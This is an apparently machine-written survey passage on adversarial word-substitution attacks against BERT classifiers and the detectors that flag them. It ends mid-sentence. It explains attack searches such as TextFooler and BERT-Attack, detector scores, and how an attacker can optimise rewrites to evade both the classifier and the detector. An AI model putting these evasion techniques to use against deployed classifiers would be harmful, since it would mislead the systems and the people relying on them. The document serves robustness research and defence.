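# Adversarial Text That Stays In-Distribution: Joint Objectives for Attack Success and Low Detectability

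## Adversarial text and out-of-distribution detection

An adversarial text is a small rewrite of an ordinary text that makes a language model misclassify it, although the correct label has not changed. Researchers use programs to search for such rewrites, mostly against models that classify film reviews, news items and similar texts. The rewrites often look statistically odd, so a defender can add a detector that rejects such input. The attacker can then search for rewrites that fool the classifier and that the detector accepts. How often this works, and what the attacker gives up for it, depends on the details of the classifier and the detector.

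### From words to a label

Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Such a list is an embedding. The layers of the network then revise each token's embedding again and again, using the embeddings of the tokens around it. In BERT, the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced at Google, every layer draws on the words to the left and to the right. One extra token carries no word of its own, and its embedding after the last layer, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the final step as

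$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b).$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned numbers that turn the summary into one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. With a logit of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive", the negative label gets $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

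Most of what BERT captures about language comes from an earlier stage, pre-training, which hides 15% of the tokens in a body of text and trains the model to predict them from context. A developer then adds one output layer and trains the model further on labelled reviews. (The ability to fill gaps turns out to be handy for attackers too.)

Models of this kind are small and old by the standards of 2026, but they are still a sensible choice for sorting text into fixed categories. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, two of which consist of film reviews. The small models matched or beat the large ones, and were faster and much cheaper. Stronger general models have come out since, so the accuracy result may no longer hold, but the cost advantage probably does.

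### One changed letter

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) describes a BERT classifier that correctly labels the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" flips the label to positive, although any reader would still consider the review negative.

The model under attack is the victim model. Write $F$ for it, and $F^*$ for an imaginary oracle that always gives the correct label. By the definition that Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, use, $x_{adv}$ is a successful adversarial example of $x$ when

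$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{adv}) \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \text{ for every constraint } i.$$

The attack thus starts from a text that the victim model classifies correctly. The first condition does not require the altered text to have the same correct label as the original. Only the constraints $C_i$ enforce this, and much depends on how well they do so.

Adversarial changes are easier to hide in images, where an attacker can alter pixels by amounts too small to see, than in text, where every change is visible. Morris and colleagues therefore sort the constraints on text attacks by what they protect, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares" breaks the one on grammar. A constraint on overlap limits how many characters may change, which rules out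 heavy misspelling. The last constraint, non-suspicion, rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", which keeps the meaning and the grammar but would make a reader suspect tampering.

### The word-substitution loop

How an attacker finds the one word that matters depends first on access to the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show directly how the output responds to each part of the input. With black-box access, the attacker can only send texts and observe the outputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the labels and confidence scores the model returns.

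It begins by ranking the words. The program deletes each word in turn, queries the victim model, and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

$$I_{w} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the score for the correct label $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. (The formula has an extra term for the case in which the deletion alone flips the label.) A large drop marks a word on which the prediction rests. BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, does the same with logits, and covers the word with a blank instead of deleting it.

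Both attacks then look for replacements for the highest-ranked word. TextFooler takes near-synonyms from a special set of word embeddings and drops any that have a different part of speech or that move the whole sentence too far from the original, according to an automatic measure of similarity. BERT-Attack instead uses a second copy of BERT, in its original gap-filling form, to predict which words would fit at that position. These predictions take the context into account, but a word can fit the gap and mean the opposite of the original ("good" and "bad" fill the same gaps), so BERT-Attack also filters out antonyms for sentiment tasks.

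Then the program tries each candidate on the victim model. If none changes the label, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that produces a wrong label. TextFooler tests all the candidates for the current word, picks the one closest in meaning to the original from those that produce a wrong label, and then stops. Because neither program continues after the label flips, the result may be only just on the wrong side of the victim model's decision boundary.

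With this loop, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, using an average of 166 queries per text. The ranking accounts for much of this drop. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. On longer film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced the victim model's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%.

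### Do the constraints hold?

Jin and colleagues had two judges classify a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports less favourable results from a much larger survey, in which 378 people read the output of nine word-level attacks. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The drop varied a lot between attacks. People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is not significantly worse than the originals, and 71.1% of BERT-Attack's. For two other attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

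Some rewrites that the literature counts as successful attacks are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they changed or blurred the correct label. To test how much this matters, Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the constraints used.

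### What a detector adds

A detector does not change the victim model. It gives each incoming text $x$ a suspicion score $s(x)$ and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score may be based on the victim model's confidence, on where the text's embedding lies relative to the training data, or on how improbable the wording is. Arora, Huang and He (2021) point out in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that the system can then abstain, ask a person or gather more information. Yoo and colleagues make a case for discarding the flagged text. For example, a firm that runs sentiment analysis on reviews to learn what its customers think cannot learn this from an attacker's text, even if the model labels it correctly.

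*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set the detection threshold, which is to let 95% of normal texts from a held-out set pass. About fifty of every thousand honest reviews are then flagged. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also flags more honest reviews.

Many detectors of this sort were built for the broader purpose of flagging input unlike anything in the training data. Let $p_{ID}$ be the probability distribution of normal input to the victim model. Hofmann and colleagues define a text as out-of-distribution (OOD) when $p_{ID}(x) < \epsilon$ for some small cut-off $\epsilon$, and as in-distribution otherwise. Nobody knows $p_{ID}$ for real language, so detectors use a score in its place, which ideally ranks texts in the same order.

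An out-of-distribution text can pass a detector that uses only the average of the text's token embeddings. Hofmann and colleagues construct a toy case in which every text has two tokens and every embedding has two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while abnormal texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average out at (0, 0), so the detector cannot separate them, even though no token of an abnormal text lies near a token of a normal one.

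### Why an adversarial text need not be OOD

"Adversarial" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) are defined independently, though they are easy to confuse. An input is adversarial if it causes a wrong output, and OOD if it is rare.

Models often classify rare inputs correctly. Arora and colleagues distinguish shifts in background features from shifts in the features that decide the label. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "movie" gives way to "book" but "best" still signals praise. Background shifts can be harmless. A classifier they trained on film reviews correctly labelled 94.4% of reviews of local businesses, compared with 93.8% of film reviews.

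Errors on normal input are just as easy to find. The BERT classifier that TextFooler attacked had 86.0% accuracy on unmodified reviews, so it misclassified about one in seven. If an attacker's rewrite produces a text like one of those misclassified reviews, the adversarial example is fully in-distribution.

The best controlled evidence comes from images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images of letters using a known process of fonts, rotations and distortions, so they could check whether an altered image was one the process could have produced. Ordinary attacks left the region of possible images almost at right angles. When the researchers restricted the search to the process's settings, they still found misclassified letters, though with significantly more difficulty. They regard these as failures of generalisation.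 *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher attack rates for examples that stay approximately inside the region of natural data than for those that leave it. The two findings are hard to compare because the examples were constructed differently, but both support the claim that in-distribution adversarial examples exist.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, found that the embeddings of adversarial texts tend to drift away from those of natural texts, and they built a successful defence on that tendency. They tested attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which do not constrain embeddings to stay near the training data, so the drift may be due more to how existing attacks search than to a limit on what a search could find. However, an attacker can change a pixel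 by any amount but must replace a word from a finite list of acceptable substitutes. For a given review, there may be no substitutions that cause an error while keeping the text in-distribution.

### What the attacker knows

Access to the victim model is one thing and knowledge of the detector is another. An attacker may hold every parameter of the classifier and have no idea that a detector is running beside it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set out the three levels that researchers still use:

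- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the victim model alone.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector, defeat that, and hope that the result carries over.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and can search for inputs that defeat both models at once.

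The attacker's level of knowledge can decide whether detection works. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detection methods for images, including one that trains a second network to tell natural pictures from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, this detector was 98% accurate against zero-knowledge attacks but failed every time against a perfect-knowledge attacker, and the average size of the alteration grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. An attack that accounts for the defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

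Yoo and colleagues tried something similar with text. Their partially informed attacker keeps substituting words past the decision boundary until the text's embedding looks more like those of the wrong class. This weakened their detector somewhat. A stronger version, meant to approximate an attacker with full knowledge, evaded the detector but damaged grammar, fluency and meaning enough that a human reader or another kind of detector could notice, whereas evasion in images required a little extra distortion.

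Attacks that ignore the detector often evade it anyway. In *DA3*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) concluded that BERT-Attack's texts are easy to detect because they get lower-confidence predictions and have more distant embeddings than the originals. Their own results only partly support this. On one set of film reviews, BERT-Attack fooled the victim model on 58.44% of the texts the model had classified correctly. A detector based on confidence cut that to 33.62%, but one based on embedding distance cut it only to 54.96%.

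An attacker who optimises against both models needs a text $x'$ that gets a wrong label, $F(x') \neq y$, and also passes the detector, $s(x') \leq \tau$. For a fixed set of possible rewrites, adding the detector condition can remove solutions but not add any. Experiments are needed to establish how many it removes, and whether the remaining texts are really normal or only score as normal on the detector the attacker optimised against.

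## The signals that expose ordinary attacks

An attack on a seven-word film review shows most of the signals a detector can use. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained longer on more varied text, against attacks including PWWS, which takes its replacements from a thesaurus. RoBERTa had labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the model labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence.

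An ordinary word-substitution attack typically leaves the classifier much less confident than it was on the original text, introduces rare words, and produces a sentence that hardly anyone would write. Detectors compute a score for each of these signs. A fourth kind of score uses the text's embedding, which a human reader cannot see.

### Confidence

The simplest score uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar input. Turned round so that a higher score is more suspicious, it is

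$$s_{MSP}(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x).$$

A defender needs only the output probabilities, and the check costs almost nothing.

Ordinary attacks leave the classifier with low confidence because they stop at the first wrong label. With two labels, the prediction changes when the probability of the wrong label passes 0.5, so the final confidence exceeds 0.5 only by as much as the last replacement pushed it past that point. In logits, the romantic comedy started $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$ units on the positive side and finished only 0.25 units on the negative side. With more than two labels, confidence at the decision boundary can be lower. With four news topics, for example, the top two can tie at any probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

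Unmodified texts can also fall near the decision boundary. A review that praises the acting and condemns the script may deserve a confidence of 0.55. Classifiers can also be confident when they are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple classifier on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews by amateurs, and its wrong answers on unmodified reviews had an average confidence of 74%. They used the AUC to measure how well MSP separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUC here is the percentage chance that a random wrong answer has a lower MSP than a random right one. MSP scored 82, where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

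The softmax function contributes to overconfidence because its exponentials turn modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *Igeood*, a 2022 paper on detection, calls the resulting distributions "usually spiky". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, raise the more basic objection that attacks manipulate the model's confidence directly. An attacker can make the error more confident by continuing the attack after the label flips.

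### Distance from the training data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, worked one step earlier in the network, with the embedding $h$ from which the classifier computes its logits. Their method, which they developed for images, averages the training embeddings of each class $c$ to get a mean $\mu_c$. It also computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how much each coordinate varies around its class mean and how the coordinates vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) to the nearest class:

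$$s_{MD}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Two dimensions are enough to see what $\Sigma^{-1}$ does. Take a single class with its mean at (0, 0), where both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. The points $A = (1, 1)$ and $B = (1, -1)$ are both at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from the mean, and each of their coordinates is exactly one standard deviation from its average, so checking the coordinates separately reveals nothing unusual about either point.

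Kamoi and Kobayashi give a form of the distance that makes the calculation easy:

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is how far the point lies from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the cloud, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data in that direction. In the example the variance is 1.8 along the cloud and 0.2 across it, so point $A$, which lies along the cloud, scores $2/1.8 \approx 1.1$, and point $B$, which lies across it, scores $2/0.2 = 10$. If the training data follow a Gaussian distribution, the density at $B$ is about 1/85 of the density at $A$, because the log-density falls by half the squared distance. For this reason some papers report a Gaussian density and others an MD for nearly the same detector.

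The defender needs the victim model's internal embeddings and a set of training texts. A company that runs its own classifier has both, but a customer who rents one through an API usually has neither.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested the score on text. Their classifiers sorted requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted, and the detector had to reject kinds of request that were not in the training data. On a dataset with 150 known kinds, MD with RoBERTa reached an AUC of 98.4, compared with 97.1 for MSP. Many of its mistakes involved requests close to a known kind. For instance, the training data included requests to send a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one out. The score may also miss adversarial text, which stays close to ordinary text by design.

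The method still works, at least on images, because it uses information the classifier mostly ignores. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a ten-class image classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings. Using only the nine directions with the most variance, it classified 94.1% of images correctly, compared with 20.5% using the other 503. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for detecting out-of-distribution images, with an AUC of 94.05 compared with 88.09 for the first nine. An input can therefore look ordinary in the directions that decide the label and still stand out in the rest.

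### Repairing the estimate in 768 dimensions

Standard BERT embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. Many dimensions are nearly redundant. When Yoo and colleagues computed the covariance matrices of BERT and RoBERTa embeddings on their datasets, the smallest eigenvalues, which are the variances $\lambda_i$ in the formula above, were around $10^{-12}$.

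The distance divides by these eigenvalues, so a discrepancy of only 0.001 in a direction with an eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$ adds $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-12}$, or one million, to the squared distance. Yoo and colleagues also sampled from a simulated 768-dimensional Gaussian and found that 16,384 clean samples still left a relative error of about 0.001 in the estimated mean. Their warning about how far this error could grow describes a worst case, because an average is normally most precise in the directions where the data vary least. But the tiny eigenvalues are hard to estimate, and inverting a matrix that contains them amplifies rounding errors, so the score may depend more on numerical noise than on the text.

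Outliers cause a separate problem. A few training texts have embeddings far from the rest of their class, sometimes in the middle of another class. They pull the class mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance, which makes unusual texts look more typical.

Robust density estimation (RDE), the detector that Yoo and colleagues built, addresses each problem. It removes redundant dimensions with kernel principal component analysis (PCA). Ordinary PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the others. Kernel PCA does the same after a non-linear transformation of the data, so it can also capture patterns that curve through the original space. The computation needs only a table of similarities between pairs of training texts. This table grows with the square of the number of texts, so Yoo and colleagues used at most 8,000 texts. They kept 100 dimensions.

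To handle outliers, RDE uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), a much older method that Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) review in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*. Out of $n$ points, MCD looks for the $h$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of points takes up, so these points form the tightest core of the data, and MCD computes the mean and covariance from that core alone. Trying every subset would take far too long, so practical algorithms improve a starting subset step by step. When $h$ is about half of the points, roughly as in Yoo and colleagues' work, the estimate can be as resistant to outliers as a median.

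The reduction to 100 dimensions also helps this second step. As *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) explains, the number of variables must be smaller than $h$. Otherwise the determinant is zero for every subset, so there is nothing to minimise.

RDE scores a new text by its density under the Gaussian of the class that the victim model predicted, which is the wrong class for a successful adversarial example. A negative review that the model barely classifies as positive is therefore compared with typical positive reviews, and it usually lies far from them. RDE and MSP overlap in what they detect because both benefit when attacks stop at the decision boundary, as they tend to do.

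Each step helped when Yoo and colleagues tested RDE on TextFooler's attacks against BERT on IMDB. A plain Gaussian density had an AUC of 94.5. Ordinary PCA raised it to 95.2, kernel PCA to 96.8, and kernel PCA with MCD to 97.7. The gain was much larger on Yelp restaurant reviews, where the plain density reached 66.5 with BERT and RDE reached 96.4. With RoBERTa, the plain density already reached 96.3 on Yelp. This thirty-point difference between victim models would be hard to predict from the formula, so a defender who uses the plain version should check it on each new model.

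RDE works well despite discarding low-variance directions, which is hard to reconcile with Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that those directions carry most of the signal. Text embeddings may behave differently from image embeddings, or the discarded directions may contain a useful signal that is estimated too poorly to exploit. The comparison between ordinary and kernel PCA is weak evidence for a third explanation, that the non-linear transformation moves some of that signal into the 100 dimensions RDE keeps.

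### Perplexity

The next score ignores the victim model altogether. A separate language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, reads the text from left to right and assigns each token $w_t$ a probability given the tokens before it. Perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the language model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick from 50 equally likely tokens.

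Rare synonyms raise perplexity because the language model gives them low probabilities. Suppose the original word has a probability of 1 in 50 and its replacement has a probability of 1 in 50,000. In a text of ten tokens, this one change multiplies the perplexity by $1000^{1/10}$, or about two. The words that follow may also become harder to predict.

The formula also shows perplexity's main weakness. In a review of 160 tokens, the same replacement multiplies the perplexity by $1000^{1/160}$, an increase of about 4%. Honest reviews vary by far more than that, since some contain slang, foreign names and typing errors. An attack on a long text usually changes several words, which helps the detector, but averaging over all the tokens still dilutes the effect. Yoo and colleagues also tested attacks that misspell words instead of replacing them. On IMDB with BERT as the victim, perplexity had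 an AUC of 55.0 against these attacks, hardly better than guessing, although a spell-checker can catch many such changes.

Short texts avoid the dilution, but their perplexity varies more from one text to the next because it averages over fewer tokens. An attacker can also choose replacements to which a language model assigns high probability. BAE, another attack that Yoo and colleagues tested, does this by using BERT to fill gaps in the text, and perplexity detects its output poorly.

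### Word frequency

Mozes and colleagues began by counting how often each replaced word and each substitute occurred in the victim model's training data, then compared the averages on a logarithmic scale. For PWWS on IMDB, the averages correspond to about 990 occurrences for replaced words and about 80 for substitutes. Excluding substitutes that never occur in the training data narrows the gap but does not close it.

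A control attack that picked both words and synonyms at random produced an even wider gap, from about 2,000 occurrences to about 30. So the rarity comes from synonym substitution itself, not from the search for words that fool the model. Common words have many uncommon synonyms, so almost any synonym chosen from a thesaurus will be rarer than the frequent word it replaces.

Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), reverses the process. It takes every word whose training frequency lies below a threshold $\delta$, finds its synonyms and near neighbours, and puts in the most frequent of them if that is more common than the word itself. This turns the text $X$ into a text $X'$. The score is the loss of confidence in the label $y$ that the victim model gave to $X$:

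$$s_{FGWS}(X) = f(X)_y - f(X')_y.$$

For the romantic comedy, FGWS changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet". The probability of "negative" dropped from 56.3% to 0.1%, for a score of about 0.56. FGWS also replaces rare words in unmodified reviews, but the predicted label usually stays the same. The substitutions lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on unmodified IMDB reviews and by 1.8 points on short reviews.

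FGWS needs word counts from the training data, a source of synonyms and a second query to the victim model. Mozes and colleagues also tuned $\delta$ on examples from one of their simpler attacks, so the detector depends partly on assumptions about the attacker. It has no specific mechanism for misspellings, and it works less well when the substitutes are common words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, add that replacing words with synonyms may not bring an adversarial text back to normal language, and the change in the output may then be too small to detect.

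An attacker could respond by using only substitutes that are as frequent as the originals. Mozes and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment and found that the attacks became much weaker, because few candidates remained.

### Four detectors on one benchmark

Yoo and colleagues compared these methods under the same conditions in 2022, using four attacks on four datasets. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with the stricter similarity thresholds that Morris and colleagues proposed. IMDB and Yelp contain reviews with a median length of more than 150 words, AG-News contains news items with a median of 44 words, and SST-2 contains film-review snippets with a median of 16. The attacks were not designed to evade any detector, and the main comparison uses only successful attempts, mixed with about as many normal texts.

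The table gives the AUC for attacks on BERT. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Detector | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, BAE | IMDB, TF-adj | SST-2, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.9 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 73.1 |
| FGWS | 87.1 | 90.8 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 73.6 |
| Plain density | 94.5 | 92.4 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 79.8 |
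| RDE | 97.7 | 95.2 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 87.7 |

RDE, either with or without the MCD step, had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model. FGWS led by 0.1 in the remaining one, PWWS against BERT on SST-2.

An AUC averages over all thresholds, but a defender has to choose one. Yoo and colleagues therefore also measured detection with the false positive rate fixed at 10%, meaning that one normal text in ten is wrongly flagged. At that setting, RDE caught 96.6% of TextFooler's successful attacks on IMDB, FGWS caught 84.6% and perplexity caught 48.7%. On SST-2, RDE caught only 66.1%, which Yoo and colleagues suspect is because the texts are short. The 10% rate is also generous, since the usual rate is 5%.

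The most informative comparison in the table is between TextFooler and TF-adj, which has stricter constraints on meaning. Those constraints made the rewrites harder for perplexity and FGWS to detect, lowering each method's AUC by about nine points, while RDE's AUC rose slightly. One pair of columns would be too little evidence for my reading of this pattern, but a further test also supports it.

When Yoo and colleagues included failed attacks, RDE's performance dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, the two attacks that fail often. A failed attempt contains replaced words, like a successful one, but the victim model still labels it correctly. RDE thus seems to respond to the effect on the victim model, while perplexity and FGWS respond to clumsy wording. Some failed attempts are also nearly identical to the original texts, so no detector could be expected to flag them. An attacker who only improves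 the wording will get past perplexity and FGWS sooner than RDE.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in *RTD-Guard* and came within about two points of the original figures for TextFooler on IMDB. Their own detector, which masks suspicious words and measures the change in the victim model's confidence, scored 98.3 there, compared with 96.6 for RDE in the same run. They also timed the methods on 2,444 news items. Perplexity, the least accurate of the four, was also the slowest at 123 seconds, while FGWS took 78, RDE 64 and the plain density 41.

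### The shifts that BERT-Attack leaves

The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues covers MD but not MSP. Wang and colleagues plotted both scores for original texts and for BERT-Attack's rewrites, with BERT as the victim model. They focused on SST-2 and on MRPC, a set of paired news sentences that the classifier labels as equivalent or not.

On both datasets, most original texts had an MSP above 0.9, and the adversarial texts had clearly lower values overall. The drop was larger on MRPC, where most adversarial texts fell below 0.6. With two labels, the minimum MSP is 0.5, so these texts are just past the decision boundary.

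The MD results are weaker. Adversarial texts were noticeably further from the training data on SST-2, but the difference on MRPC was small, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. In an appendix, they extend the plots to three other attacks and two more datasets, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The MSP shift appeared on all four datasets, but they describe the MD shift as clear only on SST-2 and MRPC, which implies that it was faint or absent on the other two. Their two descriptions of the MD shift on MRPC don't quite agree.

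Part of the weakness may come from using a version of MD that measures the distance to a single mean of all training embeddings. With two classes, both that mean and the decision boundary lie between the two clusters, so a text that has just crossed the boundary can be close to the overall mean but far from the centre of either class. This explanation is still a guess for text, because Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a single mean worked as well as class means on images.

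A visible shift is also a poor guide to how many texts a detector will catch. The success rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that their MD detector flagged about 6% of BERT-Attack's successful examples on SST-2 and about 31% on MRPC, the reverse of what the plots suggest. The plots show where most of the texts lie, but the detector flags only those beyond a threshold far out in the tail of the normal texts' distribution.

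## Measuring attack success and detectability together

Papers on attacks usually report how often the victim model makes an error, and papers on detectors report how many adversarial examples the detector catches. An attacker who faces both a model and a detector needs a single number, the fraction of rewrites that fool the model and also evade the detector.

Let $C$ be the set of texts that the victim model classifies correctly, $S$ the texts in $C$ for which the attack finds a rewrite that causes an error, and $D$ the texts in $S$ whose rewrite the detector flags. Writing $|C|$ for the number of texts in $C$, the attack success rate (ASR), the detection rate (DR) and the non-detectable attack success rate (NASR) are

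$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|S|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{DR} = \frac{|D|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{NASR} = \frac{|S| - |D|}{|C|}.$$

Wang and colleagues introduced NASR for text. Their formula starts from 100% and subtracts the failed attacks and the flagged successes, which comes to the same thing. Taking $|S|$ out of the numerator gives

$$\text{NASR} = \frac{|S|}{|C|}\left(1 - \frac{|D|}{|S|}\right) = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{DR}).$$

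Suppose a victim model classifies 1,000 reviews correctly, and we run two attacks on all of them. Attack A succeeds on 900, and the detector flags 540 of those rewrites, so its ASR is 90%, its DR is 60%, and its NASR is 36%. Attack B succeeds on 600, and the detector flags 120 of those rewrites, so its ASR is 60%, its DR is 20%, and its NASR is 48%. B is the better attack against this defended system, although its ASR is 30 points lower.

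Reversals like this happen in practice. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) used the same product to evaluate attacks on images. The largest alterations fooled the classifier every time but never got past the detector, while much smaller ones had an ASR of 49.6% and a NASR of 11.3%.

### The base of the percentages

The formula Wang and colleagues print does not restrict the count to correctly classified texts, but their results fit only if it is restricted that way. On RTE, a set of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, TextFooler's attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 72.56% to 1.44%. They report an ASR of 98.01%, which matches $(72.56 - 1.44)/72.56$.

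*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) instead divides by the size of the whole test set, which would turn the same result into 71.12%. This makes a bad classifier look hard to attack, because every text it already gets wrong counts as a failed attack. Counting those texts as successes would give 98.56% and credit the attacker with the classifier's own mistakes.

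Restricting the base to correctly classified texts also has drawbacks. Most studies attack a sample of about 1,000 such texts, and *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that this can introduce selection bias. The base can also be very small. BERT classifies only 201 of the 277 RTE pairs correctly, so each pair changes NASR by about half a percentage point.

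### When a detector-aware term pays

A detector-aware term is the part of an attack's loss that falls as the text looks more normal to a detector. Adding one usually costs the attack some successes. It pays if NASR goes up anyway:

$$\text{ASR}_{new}(1-\text{DR}_{new}) > \text{ASR}_{old}(1-\text{DR}_{old}).$$

Dividing both sides by $\text{ASR}_{old}(1-\text{DR}_{new})$ gives the break-even rule:

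$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{new}}{\text{ASR}_{old}} > \frac{1-\text{DR}_{old}}{1-\text{DR}_{new}}.$$

The left side is the fraction of the original success rate that the attack keeps. If attack B is attack A with a detector-aware term added, B has to keep at least $0.4/0.8$, or half, of A's successes for the term to be worth adding. B keeps two thirds, so the term is worth adding. At 450 successes, B would only match A.

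The rule also limits what any such term can achieve. Even if the term reduces the new DR to zero, the attack must keep more than $1-\text{DR}_{old}$ of its successes. If the detector caught 60% of the old examples, the attack can lose more than half of its successes and still improve, but if the detector caught only 3%, losing more than 3% makes the attack worse. Both cases occur in Wang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, where a confidence term kept 79% of the ASR and needed to keep 68%, while a distance term kept 93% and needed to keep 99.9%.

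### The threshold decides the result

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the detection threshold $\tau$, which the defender sets from the scores of normal texts, as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in \text{normal texts}\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the normal texts do not exceed. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the false positive rate (FPR) on those texts is 5%.

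Lowering the threshold can only raise the DR, so the defender can push NASR down to zero by flagging everything. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, make this point about their own version of the measure and therefore report false alarms next to it. A detector that flags nothing leaves NASR equal to ASR, so a NASR reported without an FPR could be anywhere between zero and ASR, depending on the threshold.

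The threshold can even change which attack wins. Say the figures for A and B above came from a threshold with a 5% FPR, and the defender then moves to 1%:

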